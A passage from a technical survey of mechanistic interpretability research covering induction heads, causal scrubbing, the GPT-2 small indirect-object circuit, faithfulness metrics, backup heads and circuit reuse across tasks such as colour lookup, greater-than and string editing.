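For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied on correlation and selected examples. In the model with 13 billion parameters, one head copied random sequences and also helped translate between English, French and German. Another head matched lines by their pattern. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which also combines a month and an animal, rather than to "grey bird". It put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. These examples show that such heads exist, but they don't establish how much of the model's in-context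 learning the heads perform. A large model also has room for other pairs of cooperating heads, which might form in the same period. Olsson and colleagues considered this the most compelling alternative explanation.

### Testing the explanation by causal scrubbing

Removing a head shows that it matters, but not that the two-step story about it is complete. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a post from an AI safety research group, introduced a stricter test. An explanation states which parts of a network matter and what information each one carries, so it implies two kinds of harmless swap:

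- If a part does not matter, its activity can come from any other input.
- If a part matters only because it carries a certain fact, its activity can come from any other input for which that fact is the same.

For example, suppose a part only checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. Its activity on the list 5, 6, 7 should be interchangeable with its activity on 8, 0, 4. Causal scrubbing works back from the output, makes swaps like these throughout the network at once, and measures how much performance remains. If the explanation omits something important, some swaps will usually lower performance.

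A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies causal scrubbing to an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. The researchers measured the model's loss on tokens after which induction often helps. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the two induction heads' activity with activity from a different text. They scored each explanation by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

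In the simple account, an induction head's query comes only from the current token, its keys come only from the previous-token head, and what it copies comes only from the token it attends to. Tested separately, these three claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the gap, but tested together they recovered only 35%. The researchers then refined the account step by step.

| Account of induction | Gap recovered |
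|---|---|
| Simple two-step account | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads unaltered | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| Also allows for the previous-token head's odd behaviour near certain words and punctuation | 89% |

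The account that recovers 91% is less informative than the last two, because it leaves four heads running without describing what they do. The refinements still rely on matching and copying, but the match can involve several tokens, such as "D" and "urs" together, and it draws on more heads than the simple account includes. When the Redwood researchers asked some researchers from the 2022 Anthropic study to guess the simple account's score, their guesses were roughly right, so they had not thought it complete either.

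A score of 35% is hard to interpret, and one of the researchers later admitted to being confused about what such numbers mean. The score can fall below zero or exceed 100%, so it is not a true fraction of the mechanism. A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct, because the test cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. The scores above also depend on the choice of tokens, and they fall when the researchers include all tokens. In a later comment, a member of the team said the work's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood Research to abandon the field a few months afterwards.

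### What has to form first

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why induction heads appear so suddenly. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of two labelled images and a third image of the same class as one of them. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. At first it chose the correct one of the two labels half the time, but its accuracy then quickly rose to nearly 100%.

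The researchers used a method they call clamping, which holds part of the computation in its finished form from the start of training while the rest learns. They identified three subcircuits:

- The previous-token subcircuit attends to the preceding token and copies it forward.
- The matching subcircuit compares the query with the keys.
- The copying subcircuit passes the label to the output.

When the researchers supplied the other two subcircuits, the network learned copying smoothly and matching almost as smoothly. The sudden change apparently arises because each subcircuit is of little use without the others. In a simplified version of their mathematical model, the output is the product abc of three strengths that all start near zero. A small increase in a changes the output by only bc times as much, which is almost nothing. Training therefore makes little progress until all three have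 grown a little, after which each one speeds up the others. The subcircuits also depended on different features of the data, with more image classes delaying matching and more labels delaying copying.

Two later studies examine how training data affects the formation of induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them. A probe that considered only where a head attends was worse at finding these examples than one that also considered what the head copies. Şahin and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Murfet (2026) on a language model with 3 million parameters. Wang and Murfet could speed up, delay or prevent induction by giving particular tokens more or less weight during training.

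The fully trained networks that Singh and colleagues studied were highly redundant. Removing the strongest induction head reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, even though that head alone achieved 98% accuracy.

In these experiments the answer was always somewhere in the prompt. That isn't so for "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", where a model has to infer the task and supply "Cairo" itself. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on three tasks that assigned different labels to the same 64 items. Each prompt contained four labelled examples from one task and then an item to label. Accuracy rose in three steps, with a different circuit at each:

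1. At 30–40%, the network ignored the examples and relied on labels it had memorised for the item.
2. At about 75%, it also used the labels in the examples, but not which item each label belonged to.
3. At 100%, the first layer combined each item with its label, much as a previous-token head would, and the second layer used these pairs to work out the answer.

The second step seems odd, since labels without their items say little about the task. Minegishi and colleagues explain it with a simpler version in which there are two tasks and no label repeats within a task. Each item then has two possible labels. If one of them appears in the examples, it must belong to another item, so the other label is correct. With K items and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K−1), and the network guesses the rest of the time:

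$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

The formula gives 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32, and networks restricted to this circuit matched it closely.

When the researchers gave each layer two heads, accuracy improved smoothly, but the circuits still changed abruptly. A smooth training curve in a large model therefore doesn't rule out sudden changes inside it. The researchers also found similar attention patterns in GPT-2 XL, a much larger model, but that evidence is only correlational.

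### How much in-context learning induction heads explain

The difference between copying an answer and inferring a task also matters in larger language models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the labels in a prompt's examples, replaced a head's output with its average from correctly labeled prompts, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

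In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it much more. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. The 2022 findings therefore hold for falling loss but not for few-shot learning. Many function-vector heads began training as induction heads, so Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism.

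Şahin and colleagues tested whether models need that stepping stone. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model but excluded from its loss every token it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the preceding token, about 32% of all tokens. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in a normally trained model, and the phase change disappeared.

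The model still learned from examples. On 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the normal model. This kind of learning therefore does not require strong induction heads or a sudden phase change. However, weak induction survived, and both models got most answers wrong, so the result may not extend to harder tasks.

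*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same division of labour in three differently built models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads caused a larger drop in how much prediction improved from early to late tokens. In the conventionally built model, however, function-vector heads remained more important even for predicting late tokens. Copying also depends on more than attention. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that, in small open models, removing the MLP block in the same layer as the best induction head damaged copying to a comparable or greater degree than removing the head itself, though an MLP block is much larger than a head.

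Induction heads are nevertheless the best-supported general-purpose part of a language model. Researchers worked out the mechanism from the weights of small models, and their description predicts what the heads do on random token sequences that no model has seen. Researchers have also changed when the heads form, and removing the heads damages the behaviour they are thought to support. They are useful in any text with repetition, and they also appear in circuits for particular tasks, such as naming the indirect object in GPT-2 small.

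The case is weaker for large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that the two kinds of head are sufficient for induction in a two-layer model, but that the mechanism is more complex in models with more layers and MLP blocks. Researchers have not yet shown that heads that translate or match abstract patterns do this through the same steps they use to copy. It is also unproved that induction heads perform most in-context learning in large models, and the ablations now provide evidence against this for few-shot tasks.

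## The circuit for naming the indirect object in GPT-2 small

An induction head does one general job, but most of what a language model does requires several kinds of components working together. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one such combination in GPT-2 small in the Redwood Research paper *Interpretability in the Wild*. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and the model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

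The task is to supply the next word of a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured performance by the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Across 100,000 prompts this difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and GPT-2 small gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They chose the task partly because a simple algorithm solves it: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

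### From the repeated name to the answer

According to Wang and colleagues, the heads carry out this algorithm as follows:

1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position to the residual stream. Four induction heads produce a similar signal by another route. Two previous-token heads have already copied "John" onto the next word, "went", and the induction heads attend to that word.
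2. At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John". They pass the signal on, which steers later heads away from both mentions of "John".
3. Also at "to", three name-mover heads attend to the names in the text. With "John" suppressed, they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit.

Two more classes of heads complete the circuit, bringing it to 26 heads in seven classes. The two negative name movers work like name movers but lower the logit of the name they attend to. The eight backup name movers contribute little until the ordinary name movers are removed.

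Wang and colleagues list all 26 heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*, but the abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted the paper, gives a total of 28 heads in seven classes. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its own abstract is also worded differently from the one on the website, so the figure of 28 probably comes from another draft. The exact total means little because the researchers used an arbitrary cutoff for the backup heads, keeping those that changed the logit difference by more than 2%.

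The S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". This role is unusual because ordinary induction would yield "went", which doesn't help find the right name. To check that the output works as a pointer, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with their outputs on other prompts. When the subject's position differed in those prompts, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves, but it fell less than 8% as much when only the name differed.

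### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by starting at the output and working back. Ordinary activation patching was too blunt for this, because changing a head's output affects every later part of the model, and those parts then affect one another. They therefore developed path patching, which measures the effect of one head on one chosen receiver, such as the queries of the name movers. It compares the original prompt with a version that has three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The procedure is:

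1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activity.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the chosen head its output from the three-name prompt, and hold every other head at its original output.
3. Save the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, set the receiver to the saved value, and let everything after it respond normally.
5. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

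Holding the other heads fixed blocks every indirect route through them. The outputs of the MLP layers still change, so the method treats these layers as part of the direct path.

The researchers first took the final residual stream as the receiver, to find heads that affect the logits directly. Patching the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, counted from zero, followed by the head), greatly reduced the logit difference. Patching the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, increased it. The researchers then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Using the values of those heads, they found the duplicate-token and induction heads, and using the keys of the induction heads, they found the previous-token heads.

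Path patching shows that a head affects a receiver but not what the head does, so the researchers had to test each class of heads further. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the subject's position and one for its identity. The researchers patched in outputs from prompts that reversed or scrambled one signal or both, and a simple sum came close to the results:

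$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1 if the identity signal is correct, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, which means the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". This is good evidence that the researchers correctly described what these heads send, although they could not explain how the heads choose where to attend.

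### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of whether a circuit is the right set of parts. Each uses mean ablation, which replaces a head's activity with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. The average keeps the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but removes the information that one name is repeated. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) the same average for the circuit alone, with every other head ablated.

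A circuit is faithful if its score, F(C), is close to the full model's score, F(M). The two scores differed by 0.46, which is 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness can't detect a missing duplicate. If a model had two identical circuits side by side, either would be faithful alone, yet a description of just one would omit half the mechanism. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads K are removed from both:

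$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

There are too many possible sets K to try them all. The gap was small when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes. When they searched for the most damaging sets, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit lacked.

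Minimality requires every head to affect the score, at least after some other heads have been removed. All 26 met this criterion, but each had to change the score by only 1% of the model's logit difference, and several backup heads barely did.

A simpler circuit of thirteen of the heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's score. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found all the parts. The simpler circuit did worse than the larger one when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but the two did about equally badly in the search for damaging sets.

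The circuit also omits the MLP blocks, although its 26 heads depend on them. Ablating any one MLP block after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of these later blocks together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model could no longer do the task.

### Backup heads

Removing all three name movers from the model reduced the logit difference by only 5%, although Wang and colleagues had expected the model to fail. Heads that had previously contributed little now wrote the correct name to the output, and the researchers called the eight strongest backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first mention of the subject, and one follows the second.

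Wang and colleagues suggested, without direct evidence, that this redundancy comes from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one part.

Backups complicate any claim that one part does one job. Removing the name movers has little effect, although they do most of the copying in the intact model. Experimenters also can't add up the effects of separate removals to predict the effect of removing several parts together. In one sequence of ablations, removing the third name mover after the other two raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

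Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of these heads don't switch on after damage at all. In their account, a backup is a counterweight that always pushes slightly against a signal from earlier in the model. When an experimenter removes the signal, the opposition disappears with it, and the head seems to start helping. To test this, they varied the signal gradually. They expressed its strength as a dose λ, which is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed, and found that a part's contribution follows a straight line:

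$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A head whose own contribution is 0.3 and whose slope γ is −0.3 would contribute nothing when the signal is intact, 0.3 when it is absent and 0.6 when it is reversed. The contribution of a true backup head would instead stay flat until the signal fell to some critical level, and then rise.

Most of their evidence comes from four larger models judging whether statements were true, where 68 of 81 directions fitted a line. In the GPT-2 small circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights. This fits a 2022 observation that the negative name movers became less negative after the name movers were removed, and that one of them began to help. The counterweight account helps explain backups, but a head's contribution still depends on what other heads are doing.

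### How the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small changes to the method. Depending on the changes, the score of 87% could rise above 100%, meaning the circuit outperformed the model, or fall below zero, meaning the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

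- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score considerably.
- Replacing activity with that from another prompt, instead of an average, lowered it.
- Ablating heads at every word, including words where the circuit uses them, lowered it.
- Averaging over more three-name prompts raised it.

The circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave the lower score on their data.

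When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at specific words, the median score was well over 100%. This result is particularly awkward because Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit in terms of connections and words. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the average was good partly because high and low scores cancelled out. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps to define the task, since a circuit tested with all other activations set to zero must also compute that a name comes next.

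Shi and colleagues compared the circuit with random ones rather than relying on a single score. It was one of two circuits that met none of their three strict standards, but it was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the size of the whole model. That would be very unlikely if the researchers who found the circuit had simply picked heads that happened to score well. About 20% of its connections could be removed without loss. Faithfulness did not decline steadily as Shi and colleagues removed more connections, which they attribute to complications such as the negative name movers.

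### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

An algorithm that discards repeated names cannot choose between two names when both are repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make more mistakes on such prompts. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a drink to", the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John, the share fell to 0.4%. The prediction was correct, but the model still preferred the right name about three-quarters of the time when both names were repeated, which the algorithm cannot explain.

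In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the model and the circuit on prompts like these. The table gives the average logit differences for both, and for a circuit they extended to fit the new prompts.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit as share of model | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
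| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% | 0.97 |

The original circuit did far better than the full model on prompts that repeat both names, where the circuit was expected to fail. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. The circuit connects only the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads, and ablation replaces all the heads' other inputs with averages. The circuit therefore cannot detect that "Mary" is repeated too, and it suppresses "John" every time. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary".

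The researchers then searched for the circuits that the model actually uses on these prompts and found the same 26 heads with the same functions. The original 110 connections were still in use, and each extra mention of "Mary" added ten more. The extended circuits reached 77% and 78% of the model's performance. The description of the heads therefore applied to prompts that Wang and colleagues had not used to find them, but the map of their connections was incomplete. It is still unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. One previous-token head favours whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer.

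The circuit also fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes on ordinary prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared the circuit with the full model prompt by prompt, using mean ablation. When the model chose the right name, the circuit agreed 99.5% of the time. When the model chose the wrong name, the circuit agreed only 15.2% of the time and otherwise gave the correct answer. Such errors are too rare to affect an average score much.

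Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors. They added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the text, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The share of these errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In the cases they traced, the added heads changed which name the name movers retrieved. These results suggest that the 2022 circuit explains the model's correct answers fairly well but omits much of what causes its errors.

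### The same heads on other text, and other models on the same task

The evidence is stronger for the descriptions of the heads than for the claim that these 26 make up the whole mechanism. Some of the best evidence for the descriptions comes from a test without names or grammar, in which Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sequences of random tokens, each repeated once. Of all 144 heads, the circuit's two previous-token heads attended most strongly to the preceding token. Two of its induction heads were among the five strongest on the standard test for induction, and two of its duplicate-token heads were among the three strongest at attending to an earlier copy of the current token. These heads seem to be general-purpose, and a similar circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares many of its heads with the circuit for a second task. The remaining duplicate-token head failed the random-token test, but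 on ordinary web text it attended to earlier copies of names.

Removing such heads should therefore harm other tasks too, but none of these studies of the circuit measured how much.

A different method supports the account of where the information travels. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a search for small sets of directions that carry the answer in six models, including GPT-2 small. One measure of a model's ability to pick the right name is 0.5 at chance. In GPT-2 small, it fell to 0.52 when such a set was removed at the repeated name alone, and to 0.83 when one was removed at the last word alone. This agrees with a circuit that detects the repetition at the second "John". In the other five models, removing the smallest sets at only one of the two places was not enough, so those models may split the task differently.

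He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, tested how much the number of heads depends on the training run. They replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last word with those from a prompt with a different answer, and checked whether the model switched to that answer. Switching more than 90% of answers required three heads in GPT-2 small, while two were enough in five models with the same architecture but different random starting weights. These numbers are much smaller than 26 because they include only the heads that carry the answer at the end, not those that help to work it out.

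The differences were larger in Pythia-160m, a model of similar size that its developers trained ten times. All ten versions were between 91% and 99% accurate, but the answer depended on one head in two versions, two heads in four versions, and three heads in three versions. In the remaining version, the smallest sufficient set that the researchers found had five heads. The heads also changed within a training run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A list of heads can therefore go out of date during training even when the model's behaviour barely changes.

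## Comparing circuits across related tasks

The circuit for naming the indirect object explains how GPT-2 small handles one kind of sentence. If the model had a separate circuit for every task, a full list of them would be no simpler than the network itself. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out that the evidence for reuse across tasks at the time covered general components such as induction heads but not larger structures. They therefore looked for a second task that might use the indirect-object circuit.

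### Names and coloured objects

Merullo and colleagues chose a task in which the model reads a list of three coloured objects and names the colour of one, as in "On the table, there is a red cup, a green ball, and a black pen. What color is the ball?" Each prompt begins with a similar question and its answer, to get the model to reply with a colour. GPT-2 small does this badly, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads.

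They first confirmed that GPT-2 Medium has the same kinds of head for naming the indirect object. One head worked differently. The negative mover heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name, whereas the one in GPT-2 Medium lowers the logit of the wrong name and so helps. Path patching on the coloured-objects prompts then revealed a similar process:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "ball" in the question repeats an object in the list.
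2. At the end of the prompt, content-gatherer heads attend to the question and collect information about which object it concerns.
3. Mover heads attend to the colours in the list and copy one of them, guided by the content gatherers.

In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses it to guide the attention heads that copy the answer. The model uses a repeated name to identify what to avoid and a repeated object to identify what to look up.

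To measure the overlap, Merullo and colleagues took the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage of path patching. This gave 32 heads that matter for at least one task, and 25 of them (78%) matter for both. The other seven account for the main difference between the circuits.

| Heads | Naming the indirect object | Naming the colour |
|---|---|---|
| 25 shared heads, mostly for detecting repetition and copying | Used | Used |
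| 3 inhibition heads | Steer mover heads away from the repeated name | Active but unhelpful |
| 1 negative mover head | Lowers the logit of the repeated name | Almost idle |
| 3 content-gatherer heads | Not in the circuit | Identify the object in the question |

The researchers tested the content gatherers by preventing them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as random guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

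### Repairing the coloured-objects circuit

GPT-2 Medium always output one of the three listed colours, but only about half the time was it the right one. The model seemed to need a way to suppress the other two, as the inhibition heads do with names. On the coloured-objects prompts, these heads spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Patching in their activity from another prompt slightly improved the answers.

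Merullo and colleagues therefore made the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head behave as they do in the other task by forcing each head to divide its attention equally between the two wrong colours. They did not change the model's weights.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

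The adjustment caused no new mistakes. However, the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. For instance, making the negative mover head attend to the wrong colours was almost certain to improve accuracy.

The inhibition heads are more informative because they act mainly through other heads. If they influence the mover heads here as they do with names, adjusting them should reduce the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours. That attention fell by 8.7% on average, while attention to the right colour stayed high or rose. The mover heads' direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. One inhibition head also directly lowers the logits of the wrong colours, but this effect is too small to explain the improvement.

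The repair experiment is stronger evidence than the 78% overlap, because heads shared by both tasks could still do different jobs in each. In the experiment, a description that researchers had worked out from sentences about names correctly predicted how an intervention would affect other heads in a question about colours.

The experiment also shows that a model can have a useful part and fail to use it. The model reuses the heads for detecting and copying but not the inhibition heads, although these are available for reuse. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about which object matters arrives too late to direct the inhibition heads, because the content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

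### The contrast with "greater than"

An overlap of 78% would mean little if every pair of circuits overlapped that much. For contrast, Merullo and colleagues point to a circuit in GPT-2 small described in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The circuit completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 makes sense. Seven attention heads bring the starting year to the end of the prompt, and the last four MLP blocks raise the logits of later years. The comparison is spread over many neurons. In one of these blocks, the ten most important neurons together roughly perform it, but no single neuron does.

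Merullo and colleagues reported "essentially no overlap in specific behaviors and heads" between the greater-than circuit and the names circuit in GPT-2 small, although the published lists share two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9. In their own count for GPT-2 Medium, three of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit also appear in the names circuit, and four appear in the colours circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities has 16 components, and four of them, all mover heads, appear in both the names and colours circuits. These different tasks evidently share a few general-purpose heads but otherwise use different components.

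The greater-than circuit also works on closely related prompts. When Hanna and colleagues disabled the rest of the model, the circuit recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences about when an event started and ended, 88.9% on price ranges, but only 67.8% on a rising list of years. Adding another MLP block and two heads raised the last figure to 90.3%.

GPT-2 small also used this circuit on prompts that it answered incorrectly. When a prompt stated the year an event ended and asked when it had started, the model predicted a later year. That mistake is good evidence of reuse, since a circuit learned specifically for such prompts would presumably not make it. But the model didn't always use the circuit when it would have helped. When a prompt had "is smaller than" between two numbers, the model relied on other heads and MLP blocks and repeated the first number.

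### Sequences of numbers and months

Counting and reciting the months both involve finding the next item in a known order. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared GPT-2 small's circuits for continuing numerals ("1, 2, 3"), number words ("one, two, three") and months. They placed the items in short sentences, such as ones about when different people were born. To find each circuit, they removed components one at a time by replacing each component's activity with its average over prompts with scrambled sequences. They kept any component whose removal would push performance below 80% of the full model's.

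All three circuits include heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 and MLP block 9. Lan and colleagues propose that these work together as follows:

1. Head 4.4 links neighbouring items. It does this for months in the right order, but not for numerals in a random order.
2. Head 7.11 passes information about the sequence to the end of the prompt.
3. Head 9.1 attends to the latest item and promotes its successor.
4. MLP block 9 does most of the work of finding the next item. For most prompts, the model's provisional answer is wrong before this block and right after it.

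Removing any one of the three heads from a circuit reduced performance by 28% to 73%. The researchers also ran each circuit, and the circuit for naming the indirect object, on the other tasks. Scores are percentages of the full model's performance, and a negative score means the circuit ranked the wrong answer above the right one.

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
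| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect object | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The circuit for number words contains all but one of the attention heads in the circuit for numerals, and it handles all three tasks. But the circuit for months does much worse on numbers. The indirect-object circuit fails on all three tasks even with every MLP block included, so MLP block 9 cannot continue a sequence without the right heads.

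Head 9.1 doesn't do quite the same job in each task. Given a numeral, its top five output tokens included the next numeral 87% of the time, and given a number word, they included the next number word 91% of the time. Given a month, it doesn't promote the next month but sometimes promotes a rank, such as "third" for "February", so other components must supply the month's name. Head 9.1 and MLP block 9 also belong to the greater-than circuit, which may mean they handle numerical order more generally. However, Lan and colleagues found more differences than similarities when they compared their three tasks with greater-than sequences.

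They found heads with similar attention patterns in Llama-2-7B, a much larger model. Removing the 86 heads in its numerals circuit spoiled the model's answers on 96% of simple sequences and 98% of two-digit additions, compared with 3% and 33% for removing 100 random heads. Arithmetic and counting may therefore share parts in this model, but 86 heads is a lot to remove at once, and every prompt type in the comparison involved numbers or order. Removing heads that most other tasks also depend on could have produced the same result.

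### Combining circuits for editing strings

Researchers who study language models have to guess which tasks have steps in common. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, used tasks whose relationships are clear from their definitions. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, alone and in chains. Four of the operations join two strings or delete one of them. The other six change a single string:

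| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The model learned the tasks with accuracy between 83% and 100%. To find each circuit, Mondorf and colleagues trained a mask that keeps some neurons active and replaces the rest with their average activity. They optimised the mask to reproduce the model's output, with a penalty for every neuron kept. They also tested the method on small transformers they had compiled from programs, where they already knew the circuits, and it recovered every neuron in those circuits.

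They measured how much two circuits A and B overlap by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in either:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30. Reverse, swap and shift, which all move symbols around, scored between 0.36 and 0.42 with one another. For comparison, two circuits that each contained a random 20% of the neurons would score about 0.11.

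The overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether one could do the other's task. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more than most, yet none of them had more than 27% accuracy at either of the other two operations. The repeat circuit could copy with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit could not repeat, although copying a string twice would produce the right answer. A circuit can also look more versatile than it is when two tasks have similar outputs. The copy circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for matching the model on swap prompts over the whole output, but only 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different results.

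Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either one, and tested each combined circuit on a third operation.

| Circuits joined | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |

The joined circuits could do tasks that neither part could do alone, but they were often worse at the parts' original tasks. The reverse circuit's accuracy at reversing fell from 96% to 45% when the researchers joined it to the swap circuit. Joining the swap and repeat circuits reduced accuracy at repeating from 86% to zero.

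These results are weaker evidence of modularity than they first appear. In ordinary software, a programmer could chain the two routines to repeat a string and then reverse it. The researchers tested the joined circuits on other single operations, not on chains like that, and repeating a string and then reversing it doesn't produce an echo. The full model could already echo with 99.9% accuracy, so joining two circuits may have restored enough of its neurons for its usual method to work. Adding the same number of random neurons to the repeat circuit could help check this. Mondorf and colleagues suggest instead that joining the circuits shifts the network's activity towards a form suited to another operation. They also caution that they studied one small model, and that setting the removed neurons to zero instead of their averages produced noticeably different circuits.

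### Shared parts without a shared method

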